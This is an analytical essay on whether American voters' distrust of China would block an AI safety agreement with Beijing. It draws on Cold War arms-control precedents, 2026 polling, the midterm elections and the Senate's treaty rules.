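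One difference between SALT II and the INF Treaty was inspection. The United States monitored Soviet compliance with SALT II from a distance, mainly by satellite. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors from each country visited the other's missile bases and watched missiles being destroyed. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, with the Soviet inspectors at a site in Utah. Americans have therefore had a rival's inspectors in their country before, at least at a few agreed military sites.

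Another difference was how tough the president seemed toward the Russians. Platt predicted in 1982 that the tougher a president seemed, the easier the next treaty would be to ratify, and later experiments on hawkish leaders point the same way. Graham thinks the advantage is real but small. When Richard Nixon negotiated the SALT I agreements, the people who most strongly approved of him were at first unusually opposed to the agreements, and he gradually won them over. But they were only about 10 percent of the public, and the agreements had broad support without them.

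Carter, by contrast, faced doubts about whether American negotiators would protect the country's interests. Platt cites polls from 1977 and 1978 in which these doubts shaped opinion on SALT more than any other factor. According to Graham, the administration neglected its best reply, that SALT II required the Soviets to destroy several hundred missiles and the Americans none. Arms experts thought those missiles had little strategic value, so speechwriters put the point near the end of speeches.

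It isn't possible to say how much of the INF Treaty's success came from inspectors and how much from Reagan. The treaty also eliminated weapons, while SALT II only capped them, and Americans found Gorbachev easier to like than Brezhnev. The comparison shows that the United States can ratify a treaty with a rival it distrusts, but the two treaties differed in too many ways for it to show which feature an AI agreement would need to copy.

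### How well the comparison fits AI

Americans continued to approve of arms control in general despite distrust, an invasion and the collapse of a treaty, but that did not lead them to approve of SALT II once they heard the arguments. If opinion on AI follows the same pattern, majorities could support international safety standards for years, and that support could still be a poor guide to how people would judge a specific agreement signed with Xi.

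An AI treaty would probably start with even more undecided people. In October 1979, 44 percent of Americans still hadn't heard enough about SALT II to have an opinion, even though the country had lived with nuclear weapons for over thirty years and knew what the bombs could do. Many people now use AI, but a large share still say they know too little to judge it. Whichever side explains the agreement first would therefore have more room to persuade them.

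Compliance with an AI agreement would also be harder to explain. SALT II set a simple limit of 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers on each side, and satellites could photograph missile silos. Inspectors could count AI chips, but they couldn't tell from the count what the chips were computing, and better software can get more out of the same hardware. Critics persuaded people that Moscow could hide missiles, and a similar case about Beijing and AI would be easier to make.

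Americans' views of who is ahead in AI resemble their views of the military balance with the Soviet Union in 1979. In June of that year, only 11 percent thought the United States was militarily superior, and 43 percent thought it was weaker. Today, few Americans think their country leads in AI, and many more think China does. In 1979 a growing share of the public wanted military superiority, which made a cap on arms look like a promise never to catch up. Opinion of China has been growing friendlier, so an agreement signed now might be received better than SALT II was.

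The Soviet comparison is weakest on trade. When Carter canceled the delivery of 17 million tons of grain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, 77 percent of Americans approved, and the cost fell mainly on farmers and grain companies. Americans buy many everyday goods from China, and most don't support large cuts in that trade. This trade gives them a reason to want stable relations with China, one they never had with the Soviet Union. It also makes punishing Beijing for breaking an agreement more expensive, which could make the threat of punishment less believable to Beijing and to American voters.

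## Whether disliking China and wanting an agreement conflict

If most Americans dislike China and most would support an AI agreement with it, some people must do both. The arithmetic used for the trade deal gives a minimum for how many. With the 71 percent unfavorable rating that Silver and Clancy report and s percent of adults in support of an agreement, the share who hold both views is at least

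71 + s − 100 percent

No poll has measured what share of all adults support an AI agreement with China. If 60 percent did, at least 31 percent of adults would both dislike China and want an agreement. That share couldn't be higher than 60 percent, because it includes only supporters.

If the overlap were 31 percent, the low end of that range, everyone who doesn't dislike China would support the agreement, but only 44 percent of those who do (31 / 71). If it were 60 percent, the high end, 85 percent of those who dislike China (60 / 71) would support it and nobody else would, which is hard to believe. If opinion of China made no difference to support, the overlap would be about 43 percent (0.71 × 0.60).

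Both figures have to describe the same population at about the same time. The AI Policy Institute's 55 percent doesn't belong in the formula, for instance, because that poll asked likely voters about standards shared with allies. Old figures can also distort the result, since China's favorable rating in Pew's surveys has risen 11 points since 2024.

*Americans favor cooperation with China despite Washington's tough approach* (Collitt, Jao and Tsai, 2026) reports that 59 percent of Americans in the Committee of 100's survey with NORC wanted Washington to work more closely with China's government. Together with Pew's finding that 71 percent disliked China, this means that at least 30 percent of adults disliked China and still wanted closer work with its government. Dislike of China doesn't explain the differences between the parties. Republicans like China least, yet 63 percent of them wanted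 closer work. Only 39 percent of independents did, though they view China almost as favorably as Democrats do in Gallup's surveys.

The nearest figure on support for an AI agreement with China covers only Republicans. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* describes a 2026 poll of Republican voters by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Seventy-seven percent supported the concept of Trump directly negotiating AI rules with China. Apart from the older question about compliance, this seems to be the only poll question that names China as a party to an AI agreement. About 80 percent of Republicans view China unfavorably in Pew's survey, so roughly 57 percent or more would hold both views. The overlap is approximate because Pew includes all adults who lean Republican, while the other poll covers Republican voters.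 The question also named Trump, whom most Republicans support, and asked about negotiating, which is easier to approve of than a signed agreement.

To find out how many Americans both dislike China and want an AI agreement with it, researchers need to break down the answers to one question by the answers to the other. Nobody seems to have published such a cross-tabulation.

Party is a poor proxy for views of China, because a small gap between the parties is compatible with disliking China having a large effect on support for an agreement, or none. Democrats are 16 points more likely than Republicans to view China favorably. If liking China raised a person's support for an agreement by 30 points, which would be a very large effect, the parties would differ by only about 5 points (0.16 × 30), close to the six-point gap that the AI Policy Institute found on shared standards.

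### What China hawks want from a deal

A breakdown of this kind does exist for economic agreements. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to separate the two economies, had YouGov survey 1,000 people chosen to represent registered voters. The survey ran from May 1 to 5, 2026, shortly before Trump's trip to Beijing. The think tank defined a "China hawk" as someone who called China a rival or an adversary, opposed Chinese investment in the United States and opposed exporting AI chips to China. Thirty-nine percent of voters met the definition.

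The survey also asked what Trump should do in Beijing. He could "try to get a deal that will increase economic cooperation", or he could take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. The results, in percent, were:

| Hawkish answers out of three | Share of voters | Want a deal | Not sure | Want a hard line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| One | 20 | 76 | 22 | 2 |
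| Two | 29 | 69 | 25 | 6 |
| Three (hawks) | 39 | 55 | 21 | 24 |
| All voters | 100 | 66 | 22 | 12 |

About 39 percent of voters were hawks, and 55 percent of those hawks wanted a deal, so hawks who wanted a deal made up about 21 percent of all voters. Without the breakdown of hawks' answers, we would know only that this share was between 5 and 39 percent. If hawks had been as likely as other voters to want a deal, it would have been about 26 percent. Hawkish views therefore reduce support for a deal, but even among hawks a deal is more than twice as popular as a hard line.

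The drop from 81 to 55 percent may overstate the effect of simply disliking China. Two of the three answers used to classify someone as a hawk are about doing business with China, so they partly measure the same thing as the question about a deal. The survey is an advocacy poll, but the hawks' answers are more believable because they are inconvenient for a sponsor that wants less economic cooperation.

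Voters were much stricter about AI chips. After reading arguments on each side, 58 percent wanted to ban all sales to China, 33 percent would sell only chips a year or two behind the most advanced, and 9 percent would sell the most advanced ones. Sixty-seven percent of Republicans and 50 percent of Democrats favored a complete ban. Generation Z was the most permissive, but only 12 percent of that group would sell the most advanced chips.

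At least 57 percent of voters (66 + 91 − 100) therefore wanted an economic deal with China but would not sell it the most advanced chips. A "chips for safety" agreement would lose the support of many of these voters, while an agreement that left export controls unchanged would give Beijing less reason to sign.

### Why people might hold both views

These results are about trade, and people may combine their views differently when the subject is AI. There are four common ways to explain how someone could dislike China and want an AI agreement with it without any serious conflict. A fifth explanation is that the conflict is real and polls haven't yet exposed it. Each predicts something different about support for an AI agreement:

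| Explanation | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Self-interest: people will deal with a rival when it benefits their country | Support depends on the terms, and people who dislike China respond to good terms about as much as others do |
| Separate subjects: people dislike a government and fear a technology | Support rises with worry about AI and barely changes with opinion of China |
| Verification: people will accept an agreement if inspectors can catch cheating | Adding inspections raises support, especially among people who expect cheating |
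| Weak opinions: most people haven't thought about it | Wording changes answers in every group, and many people answer differently a few weeks later |
| Real conflict: people like the principle but expect China to cheat | Support drops when a question describes an actual text, especially among people who distrust China |

Governments usually explain agreements with rivals in terms of self-interest. Friendly countries seldom need a treaty to limit missiles aimed at each other. In a July newsletter, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) applied similar reasoning to AI, arguing that the United States and China can each reduce the technology's risks because they see doing so as essential to their own security.

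Americans' priorities fit this explanation. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low* reports that in 2024, when opinion of China was at its lowest in the Council's surveys, the public's top priorities for the relationship were avoiding war and keeping a technological edge. These were still the top two a year later, when opinion had begun to recover. Third Way finds that voters want to work with China where interests align, as long as the United States gets concrete benefits such as jobs and fair competition.

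But self-interest can also be a reason to oppose an AI agreement. A limit on advanced AI might reduce the technological edge that people want the United States to keep. The Carnegie newsletter says that each country is likely to reduce risks "regardless of what the other does", and that binding agreements with "real teeth" are unlikely to be possible now. Someone who agrees might want strict AI rules at home but see little need for a treaty with Beijing.

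Some evidence also suggests that people treat China and AI as separate subjects. In the September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right, and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Given the share of adults who dislike China, at least 35 percent must both dislike China and think AI is moving too fast. These people have a reason to want an agreement and a reason to be wary of the other party.

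In the 2018 arms race experiment, views on competing with China were also nearly unrelated to views on cooperating with it. According to *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, 29 percent of those who wanted to cooperate with China on AI also wanted to invest more in military AI to keep up with it. In the later RAND survey, worry about China made no clear difference to whether people chose a multinational body to run AI.

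Many people see the Chinese government as part of what makes AI dangerous. American Compass asked those who opposed at least some chip sales which argument they found most compelling. Among people who wanted a complete ban, 44 percent chose the argument that AI is dangerous, especially in the hands of an authoritarian regime like the Chinese Communist Party, while 17 percent chose the argument that the United States should build the biggest possible lead.

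About a quarter of all voters (0.58 × 44 percent) want a complete ban mainly because of what the Chinese government might do with AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 73 percent were concerned about AI as a threat to human survival, but human misuse was the more common worry. People who fear Chinese AI in particular might welcome an agreement that restrained Beijing, but they would probably be among the hardest to convince that an agreement was doing so.

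Americans who distrust China might still support an agreement if compliance could be verified, but no experiment has tested whether inspections raise support for an AI deal with China.

The American Compass survey suggests that some people will support cooperation even when no checks are mentioned. Seventy percent of voters said that the Chinese Communist Party controls both the country's private companies and its military, and that helping one can therefore help the other. Sixty-six percent wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation, though the question mentioned no safeguards, so at least 36 percent must have held both views. Still, people might insist on inspections for AI that they wouldn't think to ask for in a trade deal, where cheating is easier to spot.

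Weak opinions surely account for some of the overlap, since answers about AI depend so much on what the question mentions. Many people also know little about the subject. YouGov's *How Americans view U.S.-China relations* (2026) reports that only 63 percent of Americans knew that China has nuclear weapons. The other 37 percent are unlikely to have firm views on inspecting Chinese data centers.

But people with weak opinions don't necessarily answer at random. In the American Compass survey, support for a deal fell with each additional hawkish answer, which wouldn't happen if people were choosing randomly between a deal and a hard line. Their general attitude toward China evidently influences their answers, even if they couldn't say what a deal should include.

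### The case that the conflict is real

People who expect China to cheat could support an AI agreement in principle but reject every text that negotiators produce. They might answer the pollster sincerely, because a question about an agreement can lead them to imagine one that works. Once there is a text, they have to decide whether China will honor it, and critics will give them reasons for doubt. Americans' distrust of Beijing makes this plausible, and it is roughly what happened with SALT II.

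The hawks in the American Compass survey may show this pattern. By definition, they opposed Chinese investment and chip exports, the two forms of economic cooperation that the survey asked about. Yet 55 percent of them wanted a deal to increase economic cooperation in general. They might have had other forms in mind, such as selling more farm products. But American Compass concludes that Americans aren't sure what the cooperation should look like, and hawks who rejected both of the survey's examples may reject others too.

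Some people may also imagine terms that China would never accept. In YouGov's survey, only 11 percent of Americans thought China should be allowed to have nuclear weapons. Large majorities have favored arms control talks with Beijing, so some supporters may expect China to give up weapons that the United States would keep. If people think about AI the same way, they could be disappointed by an agreement that limits both countries equally.

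Dislike of China can also make cooperation seem hopeless. In 2023, Pew Research Center found that 83 percent of Americans had a negative opinion of China, 54 percent thought the two countries could not cooperate to resolve international conflicts, and 52 percent said the same about climate change, according to The China Project's *Pew*. One 25-year-old woman told the pollster, "I don't know what we could possibly work with them on." Someone this pessimistic can still want an agreement, but the responses suggest that people who hear about a new one may start by assuming it won't work.

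The main evidence on the other side comes from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs poll, in which 72 percent supported the trade deal even after hearing its terms. But that deal required Americans to give up very little.

The conflict may also weaken if opinion of China keeps improving. As Americans warmed to China between 2024 and 2026, cooperation overtook containment as the more popular policy in the surveys Kafura reports. The two changes could have a common cause, such as Trump's friendlier approach to Xi. A new quarrel with China could reverse both changes.

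The conflict is probably real but limited. People who are hostile to China are less willing to deal with it, but in the best available data, more than half of the most hostile group still wants an economic deal. An AI agreement would require more trust than a trade deal because it depends on promises that are harder to check. The greatest threat to public support therefore seems to be doubts about the terms of a particular agreement. General dislike of China matters mostly because it makes those doubts more believable.

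### What data would separate the explanations

One well-designed survey could test most of these explanations. Pollsters would first ask members of a standing panel what they think of China, whether they expect it to keep agreements and how worried they are about AI. Lundgren and Tallberg did part of this in their experiment by asking people, before showing them any proposals, whether AI is an opportunity or a risk and whether countries should work together on global problems even if that means giving up some sovereignty. Pollsters should ask the questions about China a few weeks before the rest of the survey, since asking them just before would remind people of their complaints about Beijing.

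The same people would later judge an AI agreement whose details varied at random. The other party would be China for some people and a group of allies for others. Some versions would include inspections in both countries, and some would state what the United States had to give up. Pollsters could repeat the questions a month later to see how many people gave the same answers.

Weak opinions and a real conflict would be the hardest to tell apart, because support would drop in either case when people see the terms. If opinions are merely weak, people who like China should turn against the agreement about as often as people who dislike China, but if the conflict is real, most of the drop should come from people who expect China to cheat.

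Such a comparison needs a very large sample. In a survey of 2,000 adults, about 1,420 would dislike China and 540 would like it. If half of each group saw the detailed terms, the margin of error on the effect of those terms would be about 5.2 points among people who dislike China and 8.4 points among people who like it. The margin on the difference between the two effects would be

√(5.2² + 8.4²) ≈ 9.9 points

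Even a survey twice the usual size could easily miss a difference of eight or nine points. A survey would need about 8,000 people to cut the margin to five points.

A cheaper first step would be to reanalyze existing survey data. Kafura and colleagues asked the same people about China's government and about cooperating with it on shared challenges. They could compare each person's answers to see whether those who most dislike that government are also the least willing to work with it.

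## How far voters limit what leaders can agree

Public opinion limits a president only if voters can act against an agreement they dislike. They could punish the president's party at the next election or press senators to reject a treaty. Politicians who expect to be attacked over an agreement might also never propose it. This last effect is the hardest to study, because an agreement that nobody proposes doesn't produce a vote or a campaign.

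The events of 2026 are a partial test of whether voters punish leaders for making agreements with Beijing. Trump met Xi three times that year and agreed to an AI dialogue less than six weeks before the midterm elections.

### How the public received the summits

Few Americans thought Trump had come out ahead in Beijing. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,549 adult citizens on May 15–18 and asked who got more out of the summit. Twenty-eight percent said Xi, 11 percent said Trump, 24 percent said both gained equally and 36 percent were not sure. Among the 39 percent who named one leader, 72 percent named Xi, a result critics could use to accuse Trump of giving too much away.

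These answers probably reflect opinion of Trump as much as of the talks. In the same survey, 57 percent disapproved of his presidency and 56 percent of his foreign policy. A month or two earlier, Pew had found that 60 percent lacked confidence in his approach to China, Axios reports. His change of policy should have helped him, but people who dislike a president don't necessarily give him credit for moving toward their position. Miller (2026), in *Trump’s China cacophony not music to American ears*, says that before the talks of late 2025 the public consistently disapproved of his aggressive approach and wanted more engagement.

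After the November summit in Shenzhen, Americans were divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin, according to a YouGov poll of 1,623 citizens on November 20–23 (*Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin*, 2026). Trump's net approval hit a new low in the same poll (YouGov's *Trump approval, summit in China, outages, measles, Grand Theft Auto, Thanksgiving*, 2026), so the meeting was probably more popular than he was. But the question covered Xi and Putin together, and some people who would have approved of talks with Xi may have objected to Putin. In May, 40 percent had called Russia an enemy, compared with 15 percent for China.

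The Economist/YouGov (2026) poll's questions about the summit included one on which country benefited most and another on an agreement between the United States, Russia and China to reduce nuclear weapons, but none concerned AI. No other pollster seems to have asked about the AI dialogue or the incident channel since the two governments announced them in September, so we don't know whether most Americans approve of them or have even heard of them.

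The November poll also found a much worse opinion of China than YouGov had found in May:

| How Americans describe China, in percent | May 15–18 | November 20–23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ally | 5 | 4 |
| Friendly | 25 | 17 |
| Unfriendly | 33 | 32 |
| Enemy | 15 | 28 |

The 13-point rise in the share who call China an enemy is too large to be due to chance, since each poll's margin of error is roughly 3.3 points.

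The list of countries might explain some of the difference. In May, YouGov asked about China along with several American allies and North Korea, which 51 percent called an enemy. The November list had Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine. YouGov's results can also vary over a short time. In another YouGov survey, which began on May 18, 54 percent called China unfriendly or an enemy, instead of 48.

But there was also bad news about China that autumn. Officials reportedly told Trump that Chinese intelligence had targeted Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Trump chose not to act, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In Shenzhen he declined to raise the alleged espionage or China's support for Iran and Russia (Newsweek, *Poll of the day*, 2026).

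*Surveys Show More Americans Warming to China* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reported in late September that opinion was improving. One YouGov poll isn't enough to show that this has since reversed, and the next Gallup and Pew surveys will be a better guide. If they agree with YouGov, three friendly summits in a year did not protect China's reputation from a spying scandal. In that case, a president who starts negotiating while opinion is improving might have to defend the resulting text after opinion has worsened.

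### AI and China in the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on November 3. We can't tell whether voters were judging the AI dialogue until we know its salience, meaning how much it mattered to them compared with other issues.

AI as a whole was a low priority for voters. Hashim and colleagues at the AI policy newsletter Transformer cite a *New York Times*/Siena poll in which less than 0.5 percent of voters named AI or data centers as the most important issue in deciding their vote. That tied for 19th place, while the economy came first with 22 percent. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 percent called AI the most important problem facing the country. The polls asked different questions, and someone who thinks AI is the country's biggest problem may still vote on the cost of living.

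Campaigns thought AI could sway voters. The Democratic Party's House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centers in its public advertising guidance for almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just behind foreign policy and ahead of crime. One ad in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

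But the campaigns were mostly about AI's effects at home. The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) says candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots. Neither WilmerHale nor Hashim and colleagues mention China or an AI agreement as a campaign theme. Some of the foreign policy ads may have mentioned China, though the Iran war was a more obvious target. The AI dialogue probably neither hurt Trump's party much nor helped it.

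*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that voters passed more than 30 local measures to restrict data centers. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes apart from those measures and certain local races. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) adds that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, including the economy and anger about corruption. People can judge a data center from experience because it affects their town's electricity and land. An agreement to compare safety tests with Chinese officials has no such visible effect, and most voters would learn about it only from politicians and the news.

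An issue can affect an election even if few voters put it first. Suppose 3 percent of voters choose mainly on AI, and an agreement with China makes a third of them switch from the president's party to the other one. One party loses a point and the other gains it, so the margin moves by two points, enough to decide a close Senate race. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political action committees that favor AI safety, makes a similar argument about small groups of intense voters. So far, though, the voters who care most about AI seem to want more control over it. There may be hawks who would vote against a senator over an AI agreement with Beijing, but nobody has measured how many.

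### Trump's ratings on AI

Voters give Trump poor marks on AI, and many of his own supporters have no opinion of his policy. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of results that names no sponsor, reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels on September 15–16. The margin of error is four points, and the results are in percent:

| | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
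| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve of Trump as president | 37 | 4 | 77 | 32 |
| Approve of his AI policy | 19 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| Disapprove of his AI policy | 52 | 86 | 18 | 50 |
| Not sure about his AI policy | 29 | 10 | 42 | 36 |
| Put safety first in AI | 76 | 80 | 73 | 77 |
| Think Trump puts innovation first | 55 | 63 | 42 | 60 |

At least 37 percent of Republicans (77 − 40) approved of Trump as president but did not say they approved of his AI policy. Most Republicans who didn't approve of the policy were unsure rather than opposed. The question about safety didn't mention China or any downside, so safety was easy to choose. The approval figures, however, match those from a University of Massachusetts Amherst survey, in which 57 percent gave Trump poor marks on AI, up seven points since March, and 23 percent approved (Zapler, 2026, *More voters sour on Trump's defiant populism*).

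Neither party has an advantage on AI. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, 20 percent said Republicans would handle AI better and 19 percent said Democrats would, according to The Washington Times (2026). Another 33 percent said neither party was good on the issue, and 24 percent saw little difference between them. By October, most voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were both taking AI's risks too lightly, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

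A president could therefore face criticism for doing too little about AI as well as for trusting Beijing too much. An agreement might help with the first criticism, but so would a domestic law, which voters have more directly asked for and which carries no risk of Chinese cheating.

### Whether Republicans follow Trump

If Republicans take their opinions on China and AI from Trump, he could bring his party along with almost any agreement he signed. There is good evidence that Republicans sometimes follow his lead. In early 2017, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope ran an experiment using issues on which Trump had taken both sides. They told some people that he held the liberal position and others the conservative one. Republicans tended to move toward whichever position they had heard was his. Gallup also found that the share of Republicans who viewed Putin favorably rose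 from 12 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in early 2017, after a campaign in which Trump had praised him.

Republicans' opinion of China hasn't followed Trump as closely. In Pew's surveys, they became less likely to call China an enemy while he was raising tariffs on it, and their views barely changed once he began seeking better relations with Xi. If they had been copying him, they should have become more hostile first and friendlier later.

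In the Chicago Council surveys that Kafura reports, Republicans became more supportive of cooperating with China while Trump was courting Xi. Perhaps Trump has more influence over what Republicans want to do about China than over how they feel about it. That would help him win support for an agreement, because people can back a policy toward a country they dislike. But this inference relies on comparing results from two pollsters, and Republicans may have had other reasons to change their minds.

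On AI, Republicans have resisted some of Trump's clearest messages. He wrote that communities without data centers would end up "backwards and poor", yet Republicans in the UMass Amherst poll opposed a center in their own community by three to one. In September he called AI leaders' warnings a "HOAX", and that same month 73 percent of Republican likely voters put safety first. Goddard notes that Trump's voters do stand out for wanting to keep America's lead, though they may have held that view before Trump did.

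People probably follow a leader most readily on subjects they know little about and that don't affect them personally. An incident channel with Beijing would be a better test of this than a data center next door. Forty-two percent of Republicans are unsure what they think of Trump's AI policy, so many of them could still take his side on an agreement.

His endorsement could put off some Democrats, since 86 percent of them disapprove of how he handles AI. The gains among Republicans would probably exceed these losses if Democratic leaders stayed neutral, but the outcome would be less certain if they campaigned against the agreement.

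### What needs a vote in the Senate

Trump did not need Congress's approval for the AI dialogue or the incident channel, and he would not need it for a joint statement on human control of weapons. A treaty requires the support of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote.

Democrats will have 55 or 56 senators in January. A treaty supported by every Democrat would still need at least 11 Republican votes, and one supported by every Republican would need more than 20 Democratic votes. Any 34 senators could block a treaty, so either party could do so alone.

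Public opinion in conservative states may be less of an obstacle than these numbers suggest. In the 2025 Maryland survey, a treaty banning autonomous weapons was almost as popular in the most Republican states as in the most Democratic ones. Senators also serve six-year terms, so about two-thirds of them don't face voters at the next election. But a Republican senator may worry more about the primary than the general election, and in a primary a small, unusually committed group of voters chooses the party's candidate.

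The Panama Canal treaties are a well-known example of a vote that may have lost senators their seats. The Senate approved them in 1978 with 68 votes, one more than it needed, and several senators who had voted yes were defeated that year or in 1980. Conservative groups took credit for the defeats. Inflation and President Carter's unpopularity hurt many of the same senators, so it's hard to know how much the treaties contributed. The possibility can still make senators wary of voting for a treaty.

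Congress can avoid the two-thirds rule by approving an agreement with ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with part of SALT I in 1972. A president can also make many commitments alone, although the next president can usually drop them. But American arms control law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president accepts militarily significant limits on weapons. It is unclear whether a ceiling on commercial AI models would count, but a ceiling on the military's own systems might.

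Senators and their voters have the best chance to object to the agreements that demand the most from each country. A verified limit on AI development would almost certainly come before Congress in some form, if only because American companies would have to obey it and inspectors would need access to their data centers.

Congress can also make small agreements uncomfortable by investigating the people who negotiate them. The investigations Democrats have planned so far are about chips. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes the incoming House speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, promising a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and the Commerce Department. The law firm WilmerHale expects lawmakers to ask how the department approved chip sales to China and how it prevents smuggling. It also expects more scrutiny of American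 companies that host Chinese AI models.

Democratic voters favor cooperation with China more than Republican voters do, but their party is preparing to attack Trump for being too lenient with Beijing. The two positions are consistent because majorities or near-majorities in both parties oppose selling advanced chips to China, even when they want a trade deal. The planned investigations suggest that politicians think Trump is vulnerable on chip sales. An agreement that offered Beijing chips in return for safety commitments would become a target of those investigations, while an exchange of testing methods might avoid them if it stayed clearly separate from exports.

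### What politicians think voters want

Politicians have to rely on their own impression of public opinion, and that impression is often wrong. In the best-known study, the political scientists David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates for state legislatures in 2012 and 2014. They compared each politician's guess about opinion in the district with a survey-based estimate. Politicians in both parties greatly overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans made the larger errors.

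Broockman and Skovron suggest that politicians hear from an unrepresentative group, since Republicans were especially likely to contact their legislators in those years. A later study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior staff in Congress also misjudged their constituents' views, so the problem isn't limited to state politics.

Broockman and Skovron found that politicians overestimate how conservative voters are on domestic issues such as guns, abortion and health care. If politicians also overestimate how hawkish voters are on China, they might avoid agreements that the public would accept. But Broockman and Skovron didn't ask about foreign policy, and the error may not carry over to an agreement on AI. Both parties have favored competition with China, so a politician's mistake about voters' views on it might have little to do with ideology.

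The Chicago Council's comparisons of leaders and the public are more relevant. In 2016, its researchers and their academic colleagues asked foreign policy professionals to estimate public opinion. The professionals underestimated how many Americans wanted the country to take an active part in world affairs, which again suggests that policymakers think the public is less open to engagement than it is. But an active foreign policy can mean confronting China as well as talking to it, so this is indirect evidence at best.

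Better information may not correct these beliefs. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 state legislators access to a website showing what their own constituents thought. Only 11 percent looked at it, and those who did were no better at estimating opinion afterwards. If a campaign sent senators favorable polls about an AI agreement, many of the polls would probably go unread.

Senators who seem to misread public opinion may instead be predicting how it will change. They care about what voters will think at the next election, after opponents have had months to attack the agreement. The political scientist V. O. Key called this "latent opinion", the opinion that an event or a campaign could bring out. In 1979, a senator who saw that 70 percent of Americans wanted arms control but predicted trouble for SALT II would have been right. If 55 percent support shared AI standards today, a senator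 who acts as if only 40 percent do may expect support to fall.

To tell the two apart, researchers could ask members of Congress or their staff to estimate voters' support for a particular AI agreement with China, now and after a public debate. They could then compare the estimates with surveys of voters who had and hadn't heard the arguments. Nobody seems to have done this, so the claim that officials are too afraid of the public on AI remains a guess, though a reasonable one.

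### A barrier or permission

Some of this evidence suggests that public opinion is a barrier to engagement, which would give leaders good reason to keep agreements small. Most Americans expect Beijing to cheat, the share who call China an enemy rose in YouGov's latest poll, and politicians in both parties see an advantage in looking tough.

On the other view, voters would leave leaders room to make an AI agreement. Few people know or care enough to stop one, and many would approve if their party's leaders did. The main barrier would then be what officials believe about voters. Trump's three summits with Xi fit this view fairly well, since there is no sign that voters punished him for the meetings or for accepting a dialogue and an incident channel. But an incident channel requires so little of the United States that even a suspicious public might tolerate it, so its survival doesn't show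 how voters would react to a limit on American AI.

The permissive view also overlooks that agreements can fail for reasons unrelated to voters or to beliefs about them. The Geneva talks of 2024 stalled over what to discuss, and China may not want limits that lock in American companies' lead in AI models. Officials may cite public opinion as a reason to avoid an agreement they wouldn't have wanted anyway.

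The permissive view is probably more accurate for the agreements now under discussion. Talks, warnings about incidents and a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons need no vote in Congress, and voters have little to lose from them. Shared testing is riskier because opponents could describe it as sharing research. In the May survey by The Economist/YouGov, 29 percent thought Chinese companies should share AI research with American ones, while 35 percent thought they should not. Some people evidently dislike such exchanges even when the United States would receive the research.

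Voters could become a real barrier to a verified limit on AI, because it would place some burden on American companies, senators would vote on it, and critics would have months to argue that China was cheating. Even then, the public's first reaction would probably matter less than whether Trump, or whoever was president, could keep his own party from turning against the agreement and win enough support from the other party.
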